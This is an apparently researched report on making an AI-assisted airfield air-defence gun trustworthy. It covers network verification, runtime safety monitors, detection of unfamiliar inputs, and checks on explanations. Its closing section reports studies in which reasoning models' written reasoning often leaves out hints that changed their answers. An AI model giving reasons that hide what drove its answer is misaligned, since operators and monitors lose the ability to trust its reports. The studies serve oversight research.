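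One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If the verifier handles *a* from 0.4 to 0.5 and *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 separately, each half gives −0.1 to 0.1, and four pieces would give −0.05 to 0.05. This works with a handful of inputs, but thousands of pixels would require too many pieces, so verifiers usually split on the units instead. A unit that computes max(0, x) either passes *x* on or outputs zero, and in each case the formula is a straight line, but 300 such units could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

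Linear relaxation avoids many of these splits by keeping track of formulas as well as numbers. Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, let h = max(0, x), and suppose the output is h − x. Plain intervals give −1 to 2, while the true range is 0 to 1. The verifier can bound *h* with two straight lines: it is never below *x*, and never above (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. The lower line gives h − x ≥ 0, and the upper line gives h − x ≤ (1 − x)/2, which is at most 1, so relaxation recovers the exact range without any splits. In deeper networks the lines lose some precision at each unit, so the best tools use branch and bound, which relaxes first, splits a unit if the bounds are still too loose, and relaxes again in each case.

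### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

The founding case for proving properties of neural networks was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units, five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot show what a network does between the simulated points.

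*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle units that compute max(0, x). The tool lets a unit's input and output temporarily violate this function, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit into cases only after repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. Previous dedicated tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

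Reluplex was slow. One property requires that the score for "clear of conflict" not cross a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days of computation and timed out on the other four. For another property, it took 11 hours to find a counterexample, an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table.

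The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools in the annual competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, took less than three seconds for most of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 main benchmarks; by 2026 the competition had grown to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks.

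The winner's results on seven of the 2026 benchmarks show how much depends on the task:

| Task | Network | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 parameters, 30 inputs | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters, 9,408 inputs | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
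| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 parameters, 3,072 inputs | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 8,112 inputs | 5 min on average | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 92%, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 79%. These percentages do not predict how often a tool would succeed on a new network, because nearly a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers and the participants voted on which benchmarks would count in the main track.

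Neural network verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. But it gave ten bad answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of the vision-transformer benchmark had removed most of the images that could expose a false proof. A separate checker can confirm the seL4 proof step by step, and Ladner and colleagues list a similar requirement for network verifiers as a long-term goal.

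### How far this is from a drone classifier

Armed forces publish little about the networks in their weapons, so any comparison with verified networks is rough. The VGG-16 result shows that the number of weights is no longer the main obstacle to verification, but the images are still small. The cut-down YOLO detector, which replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A single high-definition colour frame from the battery's camera would contain more than 700 times as many values.

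A bigger problem is how small the input regions are. Most image queries test whether the label stays the same under tiny changes to the pixels of one picture. For the vision transformers, the permitted change is a single brightness step. Another benchmark covers camera movement, which seems closer to military use, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre, less than a camera on a mast beside a runway moves in a light wind.

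The traffic-sign result is the most discouraging, since reading signs from a moving vehicle is a practical perception task. No tool proved any of the 45 queries, while the winner found counterexamples for 36. These networks use weights of plus or minus one to save memory, which may make them unusually fragile. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one image classifier that was right 84% of the time when its training targeted changes of two brightness steps, and 57% when it targeted eight. The share of images that were both correctly labelled and provably robust fell from 66% to 35%.

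The squadron wants a proof that covers every image of a friendly aircraft the camera might record, but nobody can write down that set of images. For this reason, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls what the tools prove "properties" rather than "specifications". One workaround is to train a second network that generates images from a few understandable inputs, such as the distance to a vehicle, and to verify the two networks together. The winning tool settled 20 of 21 queries of this kind. The proof covers realistic variation only to the extent that the generated images resemble what a real camera would record.

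### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 proof took 11 person-years, which used to be a strong argument against proving software correct. That argument is now considerably weaker because, by late 2026, language models can write code together with long machine-checked proofs. They do best in proof languages where an automatic solver fills in the routine steps. A proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so a hundred invalid attempts use computing time but don't make the eventual valid proof any weaker.

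A proof is much better evidence that code works than a model's assurance. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026), a University of Tartu lecture, compares the evidence that various techniques produce. Language-model agents supply counterexamples and explanations, but an agent "makes stuff up". Formal verification supplies proofs that a machine can check, but modelling the problem takes a lot of effort.

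AI has reduced the work of writing a proof more than the work of deciding what to prove. A model might write the battery's corridor code, the formal rule and the proof. If it defines "aimed into corridor" in a way that is never true, the rule holds trivially and the checker accepts the proof, even though the gun can fire anywhere. A person has to read the definitions to catch this error. The definitions might fill a page for the corridor rule but are much longer for an operating system, and Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can state concisely what makes a microkernel correct.

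AI is also changing how verifiers are built. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck finished ahead of tools that research groups had developed over several years, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track. These test results are impressive, but they do not prove that the tool is free of bugs.

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September 2026. It classifies AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. AI-written code, scripts and automated tests must go through the same or similar review and security testing as manual work, and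 projects must record which models and versions they used.

Including the tests is sensible, because a model that misunderstood the corridor could write faulty code and a matching faulty test. The paragraph on AI-generated code makes no exception for code that comes with a proof, which is also reasonable, because a model could define the corridor so that it no longer constrains anything. A proof should still change how the reviewer works. Once the checker has accepted the proof, the reviewer's time is better spent on the definitions and assumptions than on individual lines. Without a proof, the reviewer has to read the code itself, and models can write code much faster than people can read it.

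### A true proof about the wrong world

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof holds only for its specification and its model of the world. If a surveyor enters the corridor's coordinates incorrectly, or a knock shifts the bearing sensor by two degrees, the gun could fire at a landing aircraft even though the proof of the corridor rule remains valid. A proof also cannot make up for the missing requirements discussed earlier.

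Proven software can still contain bugs. CompCert is a compiler that comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. Researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the compiler's model of the hardware. The ACAS Xu work exposed a questionable specification. Katz and colleagues tested one property on 36 networks and found that 35 violated it, but the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable.

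Many neural network verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round at every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network-verification techniques therefore cannot certify that the software implementing a network is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems for developing verifiers that account for rounding, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, far smaller than most image classifiers.

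Defenders reply that partial proofs still remove whole classes of failure, and CompCert is also evidence for this. The researchers who found its bugs spent about six years of processor time looking for errors in its proven core and found none, although every other compiler they tested had errors in the corresponding part. In HACMS, the proof of memory safety ruled out a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody had thought of yet. Inspectors can also use a proof's assumptions to decide what to check. A crew can check the corridor's coordinates and the sensor's alignment every morning, which is far easier than searching thousands of lines of code for an unknown bug.

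I find the reply convincing for ordinary code. It is much weaker for the battery's network, because a robustness proof rules out only a narrow class of failures.

A proof that small pixel changes cannot change the network's label for a transport aircraft in one photograph does not cover the same aircraft in fog, with a damaged wing or from an unfamiliar angle. An enemy trying to fool the network can choose any condition the proof does not cover. The battery's engineers would therefore gain most from proving the correctness of the corridor check, the path that carries commands to the gun, and the partition that isolates the network's software from both.

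## Runtime monitors that limit an unproven controller

Engineers cannot prove much about the battery's network, but they can put a small, proven runtime monitor between the targeting software and the gun. Aerospace engineers call this runtime assurance. It works best for physical quantities such as height or angle.

### How the Simplex design works

The best-known version, Simplex, came out of Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It consists of an unproven controller, a monitor, a simple backup controller and a switch. Suppose the gun is following a drone towards the approach corridor at 20 degrees a second, and its brakes can take 20 degrees a second off that speed every second. Ten times a second, the battery goes through these steps:

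1. The targeting software, which is the unproven controller, proposes a command such as "keep turning and keep firing".
2. The monitor reads the barrel's angle and speed, and predicts what both will be a tenth of a second later if the gun obeys.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the barrel out of the corridor from that predicted position.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command on unchanged. If it could not, the switch discards the command, and the backup stops the firing and brakes the barrel as hard as it can.

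*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in one line, which in words is:

actual command = proposed command, if the predicted state is in the safe set; otherwise the backup command

The safe set contains every state from which the backup controller can keep obeying the rule indefinitely, so it is smaller than the set of states that do not yet break the rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

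At 20 degrees a second, the gun needs 10 degrees to stop. When the barrel is 13 degrees from the corridor, the predicted angle is 11 degrees, which leaves enough room to stop, so the monitor allows the command. A tenth of a second later, the barrel is at 11 degrees and the predicted angle is 9, which is too small, so the backup takes over and stops the barrel one degree short of the corridor. A real design would also need a buffer for measurement errors and delays, and a rule for returning control, because a monitor that returns control as soon as the danger has passed can make the gun brake and restart repeatedly.

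Engineers need to prove only the monitor, the backup and the switch, all of which can be simple. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat this proof when the unproven controller changes. The battery's engineers could therefore retrain the network every month without losing the corridor guarantee, but would still have to retest its labels. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using a monitor to excuse a controller that nobody has reason to trust. They advise against adding one where a simple controller would be enough, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a hacker.

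ASTM International's F3269 is the aviation standard built on this design. The first edition, in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft. The current one, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally and offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at the design stage. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the 2017 edition to learned components and allows for unexpected behavior in them as long as the surrounding design keeps it from affecting safety. The standard concerns safe flight, so a weapon's designers could use its architecture but would have to supply their own rules about firing.

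### Slowing the gun before it reaches the limit

The Simplex backup either does nothing or brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is zero or more whenever the system is safe, and allow a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

For the battery, let *h* be the angle in degrees between the line of fire and the nearest edge of the corridor, and let *k* be 0.5 per second. At 10 degrees, the gun may turn towards the corridor at no more than 5 degrees a second. At 4 degrees, the limit is 2 degrees a second, and at 0 the gun may not turn towards the corridor at all, though it may always turn away.

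A short calculation shows why this is enough. The rate of change of h·e^(kt) equals e^(kt) times (rate of change of h + k·h), and the rule keeps the bracket at zero or above. So h·e^(kt) never falls below its starting value, which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt)

A gun that starts 10 degrees from the corridor is still at least 3.7 degrees away after two seconds and at least 1.4 degrees away after four, and it can never enter the corridor.

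When the targeting software proposes a forbidden command, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed one. If the gun is 10 degrees from the corridor and the software orders it to turn towards the corridor at 12 degrees a second, the filter reduces the speed to 5 degrees a second. For a machine with several joints and several rules, the filter finds the nearest allowed command by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

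The proof assumes that the gun can always follow the rule. With *k* at 3 per second, the rule would permit 30 degrees a second at a distance of 10 degrees, but the gun would need 22.5 degrees to brake to a stop from that speed. Engineers therefore have to show that the motor can carry out at least one allowed command in every safe state. Hobbs and colleagues regard finding a large set of states with this property as the main difficulty of the method.

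A low *k* makes the gun slow down further from the corridor, so it can lose track of a fast target. A drone crossing at 30 metres per second about 215 metres away moves across the gun's view at 8 degrees a second. With *k* at 0.5, the gun starts to fall behind this drone 16 degrees from the corridor. Under the Simplex monitor, it could keep up until about 2.4 degrees. The barrier is also stricter than the original corridor rule because it keeps the barrel out of the corridor even when the gun is not firing. To reach a drone on the far side of a corridor 20 degrees wide, the gun would have to turn the long way round, unless the designers let it cross with the firing circuit cut.

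Researchers disagree about which method gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues associate abrupt, repeated switching with Simplex and say that barrier filters avoid it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes similar chattering to barrier filters and prefers Simplex when computing power and time are limited. Simplex looks better for the battery, because an abrupt stop does little harm to a gun and the extra room to fire is valuable.

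### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best evidence that a monitor can work in service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, where the unproven controller is the human pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5g, five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with stored terrain data. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over, performs the maneuver, and returns control to the pilot.

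In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives the same number of F-16s and adds three F-22s. These totals may now be higher. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% is a design figure, since the designers aimed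 to prevent up to that share of past accidents, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015).

The designers' first aim was for the system to do no harm, their second was for it to avoid interfering with the pilot, and their third was for it to prevent collisions. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, for example. To define interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. The researchers then measured how much time remained before even the hardest pull-up would scrape the ground. From the results they set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An automatic pull-up that begins with less time than that remaining does not count as interference, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

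The threshold defines a nuisance activation, but neither it nor the number of saves shows how often such activations occur. To judge the battery's monitor by the same standard, a squadron would need to log every override, including those that proved unnecessary.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

Unlike Auto GCAS, which supervises people, the X-62A VISTA supervises learned software. AI agents can fly this modified F-16, located at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with safety pilots on board. In the first tests, from 1 to 16 December 2022, agents flew it 12 times, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. AFRL reports that engineers sometimes swapped one set of onboard algorithms for another within minutes.

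In 2023 the AI agents flew mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, at distances down to 2,000 feet and at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the program made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently, but never had to during the dogfights.

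This is good evidence that an independent safeguard lets a team fly software that changes too fast for conventional approval. It is weaker evidence about automatic monitors, because the last safeguard was a trained pilot, who can notice dangers that nobody wrote into a formula. The pilot also did not intervene during the dogfights. Commanders cannot count on equally attentive supervision of a battery that has to fire within seconds.

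Newer flights have given the agents harder tasks. According to Army Recognition, Lockheed Martin announced on 23 February 2026 that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres in the X-62A. Test pilots again fly on board to disengage the AI if necessary (The Aviationist, 2026). Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights.

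A parallel series of tests that month used something closer to a runtime monitor. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes "enhanced safety rules" that prevent an autonomous aircraft from exceeding operational limits set by its users. He does not list the limits or state how often the rules intervened. His account therefore shows that the Air Force is pursuing automatic limits on machine-learned controllers, but gives little basis for judging how well those limits work.

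### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

To guard against wrong labels, which a limit on the barrel's angle does not address, engineers can add a monitor that estimates whether a track resembles the training data. This technique, called out-of-distribution detection, gives each track a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

One possible score is the network's own confidence, but this can stay high when the network is wrong. Another is the distance between a new track and the most similar training tracks. Just before computing its final scores, the network reduces each track to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Engineers store these lists for the training tracks and measure how far a new track's list is from the nearest stored ones. This distance should be large for a new kind of aircraft, but it may not be. The network learned only the features that helped it separate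 drones from friendly aircraft, and the new aircraft may differ in other features.

To set the threshold, engineers score several thousand familiar tracks that they kept out of training. If they place it so that 95% of these tracks pass, about 5% of familiar traffic will raise a false alarm. They then run unfamiliar tracks through the detector and count how many it misses. The miss rate depends heavily on which tracks they choose. A flock of geese may be easy to flag, while a transport with a damaged wing could look much like the transports in the training data. A miss rate measured on one set of unfamiliar examples is therefore a poor guide to how many damaged transports the battery would miss.

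False alarms also add up quickly. Suppose the battery sees 200 tracks a day, of which one is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80% of unfamiliar tracks. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the crew would get about ten false alarms a day and a real one on four days out of five, or roughly 12 false alarms for each real one. Moving the threshold so that 99.5% of familiar tracks pass would cut the false alarms to one a day, but the detector would miss more of the unfamiliar tracks.

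An alarm could switch the battery to consent mode as a sensible precaution, but this would give no guarantee comparable to the corridor monitor's. The distance score comes from the same network it is supposed to check, and a track can look entirely familiar and still have the wrong label.

### Where monitors fail

The corridor monitor, like the proof of the corridor rule, depends on an accurate bearing sensor. If the sensor is out of line, *h* can appear positive while the barrel is already inside the corridor. Auto GCAS has a more dangerous version of this problem, because a navigation failure could in principle make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore required it not to activate when a system it relies on has failed, which prevents it from causing a crash but leaves the pilot unprotected. The battery's designers have the easier option of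 fitting a second bearing sensor on a separate mount and making the gun hold fire whenever the two disagree by more than half a degree.

Another difficulty with holding fire is that combat may offer no safe fallback. Hobbs and colleagues list stopping a car, landing a helicopter and circling in an aeroplane as safe states for a backup to aim for, but none of these is safe under attack. When the battery's backup holds fire, it protects the friendly aircraft in the corridor but lets the drone reach those parked on the ground. Similarly, a minimum height that keeps the X-62A from crashing could forbid the only dive that would evade a missile. A commander has to decide whether such a limit is worth the loss it may cause, because the mathematics guarantees only that the system will respect it.

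Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate monitors handle the two dangers in order of urgency, the aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. At the airfield, a backup that turned the gun away from the corridor mid-burst could send rounds into the village, so it is safer for the backup to stop the firing before turning the gun.

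Crews may also switch off a monitor that interrupts them needlessly. In one study of Auto GCAS that Hobbs and colleagues cite, a pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. These were interviews with specialists, so they do not show how often ordinary squadrons switch the system off. False alarms may also do direct harm. In a flight-simulator experiment reported in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 2010), more missiles hit the pilot's aircraft as the false-alarm rate rose.

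Giving crews an override makes a monitor more acceptable but weakens it. In remarks reproduced by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, the developer Mark Skoog said that in early tests of the ground-collision system, a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. Crews could also trust a monitor too much. The F-16's display shows two arrows that move together as an automatic pull-up approaches, and Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, but also that this kind of cue could change how they fly. The battery's operators could likewise become careless about the corridor once they know the monitor guards it.

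The most serious limitation is with rules such as "do not fire on a civilian", because no sensor can measure whether a target is civilian or friendly. Engineers therefore cannot calculate *h* or limit its rate of change. They could train a second network to recognise civilian aircraft and let it block the gun. This might prevent some mistakes, especially if the second network used different sensors and training data. But the monitor would then contain an unproven component of the same kind as the one it was meant to check, and a proof of the switch would guarantee only that the gun is blocked when the second network labels an aircraft civilian.

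## How explanations are produced and whether they are true to the system

A runtime monitor can keep the gun out of the corridor, but it doesn't explain a wrong label. Suppose one night, in consent mode, the network labels a returning transport as a drone with a score of 0.97, the operator agrees, and the gun fires. Several people will want to know why, and an explanation that helps one may be useless to another.

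### Four people who ask why

The developer wants to find the fault and fix it. She has the weights, the training data and several weeks, and she cares about a single wrong label mainly as part of a pattern, such as errors on aircraft in front of low cloud. The tester wants to know whether the network gets the right answers for reasons that will still apply at the airfield. If every drone in the trials took off from the same hill, a network that had learned to recognise the hill rather than the drones would pass. The operator has seconds, and can use only one or two facts that he can check on the screen, such as a missing transponder reply, though these may not improve his decisions. The investigator or lawyer arrives months later and has to establish what happened, in what order, and who could have prevented it.

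Armed forces have more reason to explain a system to its operators than to investigators. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, argues that military institutions are more likely to adopt voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of a system but don't fully address accountability. She also expects secrecy to make outside evaluation difficult.

The investigator most needs traceability, in the form of a log. For the night of the shot, the log would hold the radar returns and camera frames exactly as the network received them, the network's version and scores, the mode, what the console displayed, and when the operator pressed the button. A heat map, which colours the pixels that mattered most to the label, covers only one step in this sequence. It could not show that the flight schedule had failed to load, or that the operator had four seconds to decide.

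The log also lets the investigator rerun the network's classification from that night. She can feed the stored frames to the stored network, confirm that the score is 0.97, and then substitute last month's version. If last month's network labels the transport correctly, the latest retraining probably introduced the error. A stored heat map would not let her do this, and she can make one from the log whenever she needs it. The contract has to require that the exact input frames and old networks be kept, because compressed video may give a different score and a squadron that deletes old networks after each update can't rerun anything.

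### Five ways to explain the label "drone"

The most familiar explanation is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the camera image. In its simplest form, the software uses the image and the network's weights to calculate how much the drone score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For a tiny network whose score is 3a − b, the score changes by 3 per unit of *a* and −1 per unit of *b*, so the map would mark *a* as more important. For the battery, the output might be a bright patch on the transport's left wing. The patch doesn't show whether the network responded to the wing's shape, its colour or the shadow under it. Worse, some methods produce convincing maps regardless of what the network has learned.

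A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have altered the label. Given a track and a list of features it may vary, the software searches for the smallest such change. For example, it might find that the network would have labelled the object a friendly aircraft if it had flown 10 metres per second slower. This might surprise the developer and lead her to discover that most friendly aircraft in the training set were landing helicopters. Anyone can check the explanation by feeding the altered track to the network. But many other changes would also alter the label, and which one counts as smallest depends on how the designers weigh 10 metres per second against 50 metres of height. The change may also be physically impossible, since a transport aircraft may be unable to fly that slowly. With raw pixels, the smallest change is often a speckle too faint to see, much like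 the counterexamples that verifiers find.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original network. Engineers run the network on thousands of recorded tracks, then train a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to predict the network's labels. The tree might label an object a drone if it sends no transponder reply and flies slower than 45 metres per second. Marijan points out that surrogates are only approximations, and cites scholars who say that much of this research offers "ersatz understanding". Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 970 tracks out of 1,000. If the network mislabels ten tracks and all ten are among the 30 disagreements, the tree explains none of the errors.

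Software can also show the training examples nearest to a new input. It compares the input's list of numbers with the stored lists used by the monitor for unfamiliar inputs, then displays the pictures and labels of the closest training tracks. An operator who sees three quadcopters next to a blurred shape with a tail fin may immediately doubt the label. But the distance is calculated from the network's own features, so the four pictures may share little except a grey sky, and the display does not show which shared feature produced the label.

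A model that is readable by design needs no separate explanation. One example is a scorecard that gives 3 points for a missing transponder reply, 2 for having no match in the flight schedule and 1 for a speed below 45 metres per second, and labels anything with 5 points or more a drone. The points show exactly how the model reached its label. Anyone who reads the card can also see, before the gun fires, that a damaged transport returning early with a dead transponder would score 5 and be labelled a drone. The approach does not work when an input is unreadable, as it would be if the card had a line for "has four rotors" and relied on another network to find the rotors.

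### Checking a heat map against the network

The deletion test measures a saliency map's fidelity. Testers delete the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and record the drone score at each step. If the map is right, the score should fall much faster than it does when they delete pixels at random. An invented result for the battery might look like this:

| Share of pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
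|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| In random order | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.56 |

A smaller area is better. The insertion test works in reverse. Testers start with a blurred image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Real tests take smaller steps; *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), for example, uses 1.8% of pixels at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that nobody has to decide beforehand what the correct explanation is.

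Deletion tests have to replace each deleted pixel with something. If testers paint a drone's pixels black, they leave a black drone shape against the sky, which the network may still label a drone. If they blur the pixels, the score may drop sharply only because the training data contained no such blur. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of replacement strongly affects which explanation method comes out best. Even the original insertion and deletion tests differ, since insertion starts from a blurred image while deletion sets pixels to zero, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes the alternative of finding the smallest deletion that changes the label. A vendor who quotes one deletion score should therefore also state what replaced the pixels and how much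 the score changes with other replacements.

A cruder test checks whether the map depends on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. This erases what the network has learned, so its maps should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

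Plain gradient maps and GradCAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a more deceptive result. The shape of a bird remained visible in its map after several rounds of randomisation, although the ranking of positive and negative contributions was no longer related to the original. A map that neatly outlines a transport could similarly reassure the battery's operator while giving him no information about the network.

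Later researchers qualified these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so its earlier failure depended partly on the choice of task. The paper still accepts that a map unrelated to the model is useless for debugging it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised the layer-by-layer randomisation procedure itself. Passing is also weak evidence, because a method that produced fresh random noise each time would pass too. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some methods that failed the randomisation tests had done very well on other measures.

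*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both randomisation tests to detectors, which are closer to the battery's camera software than ordinary classifiers. But building images with a known cause is probably more useful to the battery's engineers. They could train a copy of the network on pictures in which a small white mark appears beside every drone and never beside a friendly aircraft. If adding the mark to a picture of a transport flips the label, the copy relies on the mark, and a good map should highlight it. If the map doesn't, the method is unlikely to find causes the engineers don't already know about.

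### Reasons that language models give

The language model at the airfield can explain an odd track fluently, but the reasons it gives may not have caused its answer. Here too, researchers test this by planting a cause. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Whenever a model switched to B, a second model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence. Merely repeating the remark did not count.

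DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem in text before it answers, acknowledged the professor in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. Two other reasoning models did so in 47% and 68%. The three models acknowledged less obvious cues less often. When a black square marked the answer, they mentioned it 17% to 35% of the time, and when a user merely asked "Are you sure?", every model acknowledged the effect rarely or never. Training may be partly responsible. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of a reward model, which scores answers during training, it preferred reasoning that left out the cue.

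Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 70% of them, ranging from 40% to 90% by model. The reasoning acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys 79% of the time, but acknowledged the claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time. At the airfield, the equivalent of that last hint would be a note that the previous shift had classed the track as a drone.

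These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%, 59% and 75% in the three experiments. Young suggests his figure is higher than Chen and colleagues' because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition and the model may have changed. Even on his own data, a different automatic judge raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and the rate for the professor hint from 54% to 97%. A contract requiring "90% faithful reasoning" would be meaningless unless it also specified the hints and the judge.

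An operator who reads only the final answer may see the hint mentioned even less often than these figures suggest. In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only about 29% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. The battery's log should therefore keep the reasoning text, even if the console displays only the answer.

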